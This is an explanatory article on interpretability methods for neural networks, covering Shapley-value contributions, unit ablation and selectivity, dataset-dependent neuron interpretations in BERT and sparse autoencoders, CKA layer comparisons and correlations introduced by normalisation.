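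For the product, the first unit to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each unit averages one half over the two orders. For the larger activation, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each average is again one half.

| Output, with U = V = 1 | Output with both units | Output with one unit | Fall when either is removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U + V | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
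| U × V | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Larger of U and V | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

In each case the Shapley values add up to the whole output, a property called efficiency. The drops in output after single removals add up to the whole output only for the sum.

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues used this method to compare what units do with how active they are. They calculated a Shapley value for each unit at every time step, so each unit had a "contribution" curve to set beside its activity curve.

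The first experiment fed 30 sine waves into one artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves together, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself. When the neuron also doubled the total, each contribution was twice as large but had the same shape, so it still correlated perfectly with the wave. A third version of the neuron passed the total through a function that squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1. This distorted the contributions, because the effect of adding one wave depended on which other waves were present.

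They then studied an echo state network. This is a type of recurrent network, so its units feed back into one another over time. Its internal connections stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the units' activations into an output. Their network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers. After training, it ran on its own, with its output feeding back into the units.

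Even 36 units can form about 69 billion subsets, so Fakhar and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the units. They removed a unit by setting all its incoming and outgoing connections to zero.

A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution to the output. Unit 32's activation stayed almost flat, between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet the unit made a large contribution. Correlations between each unit's activity curve and its contribution curve ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative. The units with the most positive, the most negative and no correlation had very similar activity, but their contributions were quite different.

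The readout weights partly explained this. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in its activity but greatly in its contribution to the output, while the unit with the smallest weight varied greatly in its activity but little in its contribution. This pattern held in 50 repeats with different random starting points. As in the small network, one could not infer a unit's outgoing weight from its activity.

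### Does removing a unit also change the others?

In a recurrent network, removing one unit also alters the activity of the units that receive its signals, which in turn alter others. The lost output may therefore come partly from changes in other units. This objection matters here because the readout is linear. Apart from a constant, the output is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its readout weight. If a unit's contribution were only its own term in that sum, it would correlate perfectly with the unit's activity, with a coefficient of +1 or −1, because multiplying by a weight can rescale or flip a curve but can't change its shape.

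The differences in shape must therefore come from the removals and their consequences. Fakhar and colleagues agree, and attribute the gap between activity and contribution to changes in how the remaining units interact. They measured a total effect, which includes everything a unit does through other units. This shows how the output depends on the unit, but not that the signal the unit sends directly to the readout differs in shape from its recorded activity.

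Two features of the experiment make the contributions harder to interpret. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each removal to keep the network stable, which changed the remaining units' weights and could let them make up for some of the loss. They report that this retraining did not affect the overall pattern. The network also fed its output back into itself, so a removal could shift the timing of the series. The damaged network's output might then differ greatly from the original at a given moment, even if it still produced the same kind of curve. Fakhar and colleagues found a similar gap in a 100-unit network that only had to produce a wave of the right frequency, although timing shifts could have affected the contributions there too.

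In a standard feedforward network, removing a unit leaves all earlier layers and the other units in its layer unchanged, so the results for unit 32 do not apply directly, but the outgoing weights still matter. In the last hidden layer, if the readout is linear, setting a unit to zero removes exactly its activation times its outgoing weight from the output. Two units with identical activity can therefore have opposite effects if their weights have opposite signs, and a unit with weak activity can have a strong effect if its weight is large.

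### The dispute over selective units

Before these studies, researchers had argued over whether a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class than to others, shows how important it is. Many accounts of image classifiers describe units by what excites them most, such as dogs or wheels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units mattered most. They borrowed an index from neuroscience:

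selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and m₂ is its mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They studied three image classifiers: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and one with 50 layers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images increased. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, a unit's selectivity should have been strongly correlated with the increase in loss. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to increase the loss less. In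 the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing the others.

Differences between layers could have produced some of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. In the convolutional networks, selectivity increased in later layers, while removing units did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers would therefore make selective units look less important, even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, they found that most of the negative correlation came from early layers and that later layers showed no correlation.

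They concluded that analysing networks through highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance. But they had measured only class selectivity, and they warned that the results might not apply to units selective for other features.

Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy separately for each class. In a network that classifies scenes, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class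 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

For more than half the units in the layer Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will always turn up some large losses by chance, so they also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. These removals did less damage to individual classes.

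They confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it affected overall accuracy, but it was a good predictor of the largest loss in any one class. They also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when they removed a unit. A simple classifier using the unit's selectivity for each class was right 38 per cent of the time on networks not used to train it, compared with about 0.3 per cent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. A unit's responses are therefore informative about its effects in these networks, though the classifier was wrong more often than not.

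### Units that respond to snow, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on 365 types of scene, and looked for concepts that were not among those classes. For each unit, they marked the parts of each image where it was most active. They compared these parts with the areas that a separate program labelled as snow, trees, heads and so on, and gave the unit the label with the greatest overlap. One unit in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes, although the training data contained no aeroplane label.

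They tested what the units did by removing them and measuring how well the network could tell one type of scene from all the others. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this task. For ski resorts, the four most important of the layer's 512 units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy across all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
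| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 per cent. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each scene type, accuracy on that type fell to an average of 53.0 per cent. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the result is not due to choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

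This experiment starts from units' effects and finds meaningful responses, whereas an analyst with only recordings has to infer effects from responses. Bau and colleagues tested this inference in a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. In this case, the units chosen by correlation did help to produce trees.

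Even so, almost half the tree area remained, so other units must also produce trees. In a similar network trained on kitchens, one unit's activity predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the network often generated large windows when that unit was inactive.

A unit's effect can also depend on where in the image it is switched on. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 units associated with doors, the network added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window. When they did the same in the sky or on a tree, it almost never produced one. Calling these "door units" is therefore a fair description of what they respond to, but it leaves out how their effect depends on location.

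### Training networks without selectivity

Removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, also point out that removals can mislead when several units carry the same information, since the remaining units make up for the loss. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who confirmed that selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time but found signs that selectivity was useful when they removed units cumulatively. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes this benefit as mild.

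Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the selectivity of whole networks during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting and measured accuracy on test images.

In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity by setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Selectivity could fall to about a third of its normal level before accuracy dropped back to where it had started. In ResNet20, a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. In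 ResNet18, the strongest reward lowered accuracy to about 25 per cent.

The penalty could in principle have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the final two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network.

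These results show that image classifiers can work well with little class selectivity. A network trained in the usual way may still depend on selective units, even if another network can do without them. The results also don't contradict the findings of Bau and colleagues, whose units responded to snow and trees, which appear in many kinds of scene. A snow detector may score low on class selectivity because it responds to several kinds of winter scene, and still be essential for recognising ski resorts.

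*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes that looking at class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. This is reasonable for selectivity as a general measure of importance but too strong for specific predictions, since experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that a unit's preferred classes help predict which classes will lose accuracy when the unit is removed.

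### Analysing contributions instead of activations

More recent work looks for patterns in what units contribute to the output, and not in their activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, introduced a method of this kind, CODEC. Shapley values need many runs of the network for each result, so CODEC estimates contributions from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

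contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

The standard version of CODEC uses Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual values. The contributions then add up to the output score, as Shapley values do.

In the small network, all four units have an activation of 1 when both inputs are 1. Their contributions to y are 1 for A, 1 for B, −2 for C and 0 for D. These activations alone do not show that A and B raise y, C lowers it and D has no effect.

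Melander and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, on 50,000 photographs and calculated contributions to the score of the class it ranked highest for each one. At every depth they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (each channel is one filter's map of activations) than the activations were. Many channels were therefore active but had little effect on the score. Some highly active channels lowered it. Their activations alone could not show this, because ReLU activations are never negative.

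They then trained a sparse autoencoder to express the contributions as a small number of recurring patterns, or "modes", each a group of channels that tend to contribute together. For comparison, they trained another on the activations. The contribution modes corresponded more closely to the photographs' classes than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. But this comparison favors contributions. Each contribution is calculated for the class that the network ranked highest, so the derivative already contains information about the predicted class.

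Removing channels is a fairer test. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the closest mode and removed the channels with the most weight in it. For black widow spiders, they used the two closest modes, and removing 2 per cent of the selected channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on others. Contribution modes were a better guide than activation modes to which channels a class depended on. Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels by contribution modes disabled the target class with fewer removals, and keeping only the chosen channels preserved it better.

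Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, but they calculate them from gradients, and the causal evidence comes from the removals that follow. Their analysis of modes uses only positive contributions. In the small network, this would leave out C, which the network needs to compute exclusive or.

They also tried CODEC on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Contribution modes were again a better guide to what to remove than activation modes, but the removals were less effective overall than in ResNet-50. In language models, they have so far studied only how the method scales, so it remains open whether contributions would also distinguish units that affect the output from those that are merely active.

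## How far does a correlation depend on the inputs that were tested?

Activations and contributions both come from running a network on a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs determines which features occur together. Changing the dataset can therefore change which units correlate, as it did for A and B, and what a single unit appears to mean.

In the small network, B copies x₂ and ignores x₁. In the dataset of 100 inputs where x₁ and x₂ usually agree, 50 inputs activate B, and x₁ also equals 1 in 45 of those. A researcher who looked only at those 50 inputs could easily label B an "x₁ detector". If x₁ and x₂ were independent, x₁ would equal 1 in only half the cases that activate B, and the label would look wrong.

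Features that are rare in the test text cause a similar problem. A unit that responds to both numbers and quoted speech may look like a number detector when tested on an encyclopaedia and a dialogue detector when tested on a novel.

### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came across this problem while trying to interpret neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on four collections of text: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other extracts from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

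One example was neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection alone suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have little in common.

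To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 neurons). The rest contained ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

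| Sentences shown | Number tested | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful part of the model.

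The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the BERT study gave no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95 per cent intervals of about 61 to 91 per cent for neurons, 66 to 91 for random directions and 6 to 31 for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error, but the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

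Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Narrow datasets.** Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The top sentences in each collection therefore come from different regions.
- **Local clusters.** BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction itself has no meaning. A measure of how closely the top sentences resembled one another's neighbourhoods was about 2.6 times higher for sets with a pattern than for sets without one.
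- **Annotator error.** People can see patterns that are not there. The six annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

Unusual sentences made the second problem worse. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these questions out, and even when they left out the most distant 10 per cent.

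Some associations between BERT's neurons and particular words hold across collections of sentences, but most of those found in one collection don't carry over to the others. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 per cent of pairs. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs showed one. Only about 1.6 per cent showed the same trend in all four collections, although chance alone would almost never produce this.

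The study examined only BERT's final layer in depth. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion also occurs in earlier layers, based on an informal look at layers 2 and 7.

### Do features in newer models have the same problem?

Researchers often look for sparse autoencoder features that represent reasoning by comparing the features' activations on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary writing. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects these words will appear to detect reasoning.

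Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in six open models. They took each feature's highest activation in each text and ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

For the 100 highest-ranked features in each test, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated the feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the three models studied most closely, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted each feature's strongest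 response, which probably raised these percentages somewhat. Even so, a few words were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature.

They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposed what each feature detected. It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should not activate it. It found both kinds of counterexample and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

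This test is demanding because a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could also fail it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. They also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favour accompanying words. In a simplified mathematical model, reasoning text contains one stable cue and content that varies in many ways. The penalty that keeps few features active preserves the cue but suppresses most of the varied content.

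Some descriptions of features still fit when the dataset changes. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that responds to signs of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements. The description came from a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, but it also fitted the feature's top examples in a large collection of chatbot conversations. Using only the description, GPT-5 predicted the feature's activation on 24 further cases with a correlation of 0.67. Those cases came from the original dataset, so only the chatbot examples are evidence that the description applies beyond it.

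Researchers now also look at examples that activate a feature less strongly. *DECODE* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures in automated explanations, draws examples from four levels of activation strength and checks whether each explanation separates them from random texts that do not activate the feature. This helps catch explanations that are too broad, but the method cannot reliably separate features that usually occur together. In the 100-input dataset, for example, the wrong label for B, "x₁ detector", would still classify 90 inputs correctly.

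A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a dataset, so a correlation involving those features depends on that dataset as well as on the inputs tested. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that features were less consistent from one training run to another when the autoencoder was trained on text outside the training distribution of the model being studied. Features were most consistent after training on web text, less consistent after training on text the model had generated, and least consistent after training on instruction datasets.

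### Comparing whole layers

Correlations between features also affect comparisons of whole networks. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and unit 5 in one need not correspond to unit 5 in the other. Researchers therefore often compare which inputs each network treats as similar. The linear version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this in four steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations in one layer of each, and subtract each unit's average.
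2. For each pair of inputs, i and j, multiply the first network's activations on i by its activations on j, unit by unit, and add up the products. The resulting table, K, is a representational similarity matrix. It has one row and one column per input.
3. Make the same table, L, for the second network.
4. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

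If each layer has only one unit, CKA equals the square of Pearson's coefficient. Suppose one network contains only unit A, which copies x₁, and another contains only unit B, which copies x₂. Their CKA is 0 when the two inputs are independent but 0.64 when they usually agree, even though each network copies a different input in both cases.

Cui and colleagues found an extreme case of this in their scrambled image classifiers, whose first layers looked almost identical until they corrected the score. The correction starts with a third table, K⁰, which contains the similarities between the inputs themselves. It then uses linear regression to find how much of K this table can predict, and subtracts that part:

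corrected K = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They do the same for L. They then remove the negative eigenvalues from both tables, because CKA requires tables without them, and calculate CKA as before.

In a test with 50 newly trained classifiers, the correction made the most difference in the third and fourth blocks of layers, where ordinary CKA distinguished none of the 50 from the scrambled baseline and the corrected score distinguished all of them.

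In another test, Cui and colleagues further trained copies of a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected copies trained on languages more similar to English to stay closer to the original model. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. But the correction barely improved predictions of whether two image classifiers would have similar accuracy on distorted pictures, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

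For the two one-unit networks, the correction lowers the score from 0.64 to the correct value, 0. It works there because the inputs consist only of x₁ and x₂. For photographs, the correction uses similarity between pixels, and two pictures of faces can have very different pixels even though both contain hair and eyes. Subtracting pixel similarity may therefore leave most of the correlation between hair and eyes in place. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarities in the previous layer. This helped in deep layers, but it discards everything the earlier layers have computed, and so eventually removes the functional similarity that researchers want to measure.

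### Hair, eyes and leaked pixels

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the example of two networks that recognise faces, where one might use hair and the other eyes. The two would have a high CKA on ordinary photographs because hair and eyes appear together. The survey describes a test for this by Jones and colleagues, who generated images that produced the same activations in one network as real photographs did, but without preserving features that the network ignored. On these images, that network's similarity to other networks fell sharply.

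Dujmović and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, trained networks on images with an added pixel that revealed the correct class. The networks could learn to use this pixel as a shortcut. The pixel's placement affected how similar these networks appeared to one trained on ordinary images.

Measured similarity also depends on the number of inputs. In a comparison of two image classifiers, Williams and colleagues found that similarity tended to fall as they added inputs, and settled only once there were enough inputs relative to the number of units. Davari and colleagues started with two identical sets of activations and found that moving the activations for just one input in one set could reduce the CKA between them almost to zero, without affecting how well the classes could be separated.

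The choice of inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that respond to directions on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and so are the four test directions. If the two sets line up, each test direction activates one unit, and the similarity between the responses to any two different test directions is 0. If the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the responses to neighbouring test directions have a similarity of 0.5. CKA between the two versions is about 0.82 on these four inputs, although a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either.

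### Testing on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of dataset can affect CKA. They compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of a given pair of models could vary considerably between datasets. But if one pair was more similar than another on one dataset, the same was usually true on a second, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets.

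Consistency varied widely around that average. It was highest among models trained on unlabelled images and lowest in comparisons between models trained on labelled images and those trained on captioned images. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave orderings unlike those from most other datasets. A result from everyday photographs may therefore not apply to medical scans.

Agreement across datasets is useful evidence only if the datasets differ in the relevant way. If hair and eyes appear together in all 23 datasets, testing a unit on all of them cannot show which of the two it responds to. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a description that fails on a second dataset may be wrong, or it may be right but incomplete. For example, "number detector" is an incomplete description of a unit that also responds to quoted speech.

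### Making features vary independently

A more direct solution is to build a test set in which the candidate features are uncorrelated. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) did this with synthetic images that combined shapes, textures and colours independently. If a unit's activation follows shape in such a set, a correlation between shape and colour cannot explain it.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. Earlier studies had trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect whether the model was being tested. Test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

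Devbunova separated the two using four kinds of prompt: prompts from standard tests, prompts from real users, user requests that another language model had rewritten in a test format, and conversational prompts from a dialogue test. The table gives the percentage of each kind that probes of Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

| Training data for the probe | Standard test questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | User requests in test format |
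|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests and user requests only | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the prompts' format. Prompt length did not explain its results, because Devbunova had matched the two kinds of prompt for length in the probe's training data. Formal language did not explain them either, since rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

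It is less clear what the second probe learned. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a later study, describes it as recovering a genuine signal of context. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and the user requests from another source, so the probe may have learned to tell these sources apart. Devbunova acknowledges that some prompts were approximations. A balanced design removes the correlation between the features the researcher chose to vary, but other features can still be correlated with them.

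Balanced inputs also do not guarantee that all features count equally. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks that each learned to report two features. The similarity scores were heavily biased by which features the networks represented more strongly, although networks trained on the same pair should have scored as the most similar.

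### Reweighting the inputs

If a balanced test set is not available, researchers can sometimes give rare combinations more weight. In the 100-input dataset, x₁ and x₂ are equal in 90 inputs and different in 10. Counting each of those 10 inputs nine times gives all four combinations the same total weight and lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.8 to 0.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each input, gives 180² / 900 = 36, so the 100 inputs provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also requires some inputs in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

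Reweighting can also be used to estimate a correlation over a whole dataset from a selected sample, without removing correlations between features. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it to test descriptions of neurons in image classifiers more cheaply. Measuring how well a neuron's activation correlated with a concept by paying people to label every image would have cost about $600 for each neuron and description. They instead chose images likely to be informative, such as those with both a high activation and signs of the concept, and weighted them to correct for the selection. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than choosing images at random.

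The method gives a fairer picture than looking only at top examples, because it estimates the correlation across all activation levels. But the weights are designed to reproduce the original dataset, so if hair and eyes occur together there, a neuron that responds to eyes will still correlate with hair.

### The cost of unusual inputs

A test set with uncorrelated features may contain inputs unlike any the network receives in use. If every dog in the training data appeared on grass, training never affected how the network responds to a dog without grass. A test with dogs on sand may show which feature activates a unit, but it may also produce behaviour that would never occur on normal inputs.

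Features from sparse autoencoders are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared 200 familiar kinds of images with 200 from other datasets, using a vision-language model to judge whether the most active features fitted each image. Unfamiliar images more often activated features that had little to do with their content, especially in later layers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests a reason. Each feature has a boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't, and training does not calibrate that boundary for data outside the training distribution. Neither paper tested images made to separate correlated features, so this is indirect evidence about decorrelated test sets.

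The same concern applies to some of the experiments on language models. Web text with "wait" inserted at random is not normal writing, and few people phrase a request to a chatbot as a multiple-choice question. Ma and colleagues' paraphrases are closer to normal text because they keep the reasoning and change only the wording. Changing one feature of a natural input at a time is often a reasonable compromise, although some features, such as an object's shape and outline, can't be changed separately.

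The best inputs depend on the claim. To predict when a unit will be active in normal use, a researcher needs data that resembles normal use, including its correlations. B does predict x₁ well in the dataset where the two inputs usually agree, but claiming that B responds to x₁ requires inputs in which x₁ changes and x₂ does not.

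## How far does the architecture shape unit statistics?

The network's design produces some correlations between units that would remain even if every feature of the test inputs varied independently. Any step that rescales or recentres a whole layer links all its units, whatever they respond to.

### A shared gain

Suppose each unit in a layer has its own signal, uᵢ, and its activation is that signal multiplied by a factor, g, which is the same for the whole layer on a given input:

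hᵢ = g × uᵢ

Such a factor is a gain, like the volume control on an amplifier. Let g and the signals all be independent of one another, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The average of g² is then 1² + 0.25 = 1.25, and so is the average of each uᵢ². For any two units:

- Covariance: 1.25 × 1 × 1 − 1 = 0.25
- Variance of each unit: 1.25 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.5625
- Correlation: 0.25 / 0.5625, or about 0.44

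The two signals are unrelated, and changing one has no effect on the other unit. The correlation comes entirely from g.

In general, the covariance is the variance of g multiplied by the means of the two signals. If either signal has a mean of 0, the gain produces no correlation, and if the means have opposite signs, the correlation is negative. ReLU units are especially prone to the problem because their activations are never negative, so any unit that is ever active has a positive mean. The correlation is also higher when the signals vary less, rising to 0.76 with a signal variance of 0.0625 instead of 0.25.

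An image's contrast can scale the activations throughout an image classifier. Doubling the contrast doubles each pixel's distance from mid-grey. If mid-grey is encoded as 0 and the network uses only ReLU units, with no normalisation steps and no biases (constants added to each unit's sum), this doubles every activation in every layer. With biases, the scaling is not exact, but high-contrast images still tend to raise many units' activations at once. Position in the text can have a similar effect in language models, many of which produce far larger activations on the first token (a word or piece of a word) than on later ones.

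Partial correlation works well for removing correlation caused by a shared gain. In the example, each unit correlates with g at 0.67, and the correlation between the units is 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.44, so adjusting for g reduces it to 0. Researchers don't usually record g, but the average activation of a large layer approximates it if the units' own signals are independent. If many units respond to the same content, the average also reflects that content, and adjusting for it could remove correlations that come from a shared computation.

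### Normalisation

Most modern networks contain steps that rescale each layer's activations to keep them in a convenient range. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, use RMSNorm, whose core formula is:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(ε + average of x²)

The average is over all the coordinates of the layer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every coordinate leaves the result almost unchanged, so RMSNorm removes the gain due to the overall size of the activations. But it also introduces a new gain, because it divides every coordinate by the same number, which depends on all of them.

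If a layer's four coordinates are all 1, they stay at 1 after normalisation. If the fourth rises to 7, the divisor becomes √13, or about 3.6, so the other three fall to 0.28 and the fourth becomes 1.94. Across a dataset that contains both cases, the first three coordinates correlate perfectly with one another and at −1 with the fourth, although the first three were always 1 before normalisation.

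Unlike a correlation due to contrast, this one reflects a causal link inside the network, because changing the fourth coordinate changes what later layers receive from the other three. But the same link exists between every pair of coordinates in the layer, so finding it doesn't help identify what any of them is for. Some units in language models, called "entropy neurons", seem to work mainly through this link. They increase the divisor in the final normalisation step, which shrinks all the word scores and makes the model less confident. They have little direct effect on the score of any particular word.

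Layer normalisation, which BERT uses, first subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one. The results must add up to 0, so if one coordinate rises, the others must together fall by the same amount. For N independent coordinates with equal variances, the subtraction creates a correlation of −1/(N − 1) between each pair. That is −0.33 for four coordinates but only −0.001 for BERT's 768.

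The subtraction can have a much larger effect if one coordinate varies far more than the rest. It removes the same small fraction of that coordinate's value from every other coordinate, so they all vary partly with it. For example, if a layer has 100 independent coordinates and one has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, any two of the others correlate at about 0.5 after the subtraction.

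### A few very large coordinates

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often develop a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. Pearson's coefficient for a single coordinate does not depend on that coordinate's scale, but the large ones can dominate scores that compare whole layers.

For example, suppose two networks each have a layer of 768 coordinates. In each network, 767 of them are independent, have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other network. The remaining coordinate has a variance of 100 and is identical in both. With enough inputs, the two layers' CKA is 100² / (100² + 767), or 0.93. Without that coordinate, it is 0. Cosine similarity between a network's activations on two texts has the same weakness, since one coordinate that is always large makes any two texts look alike.

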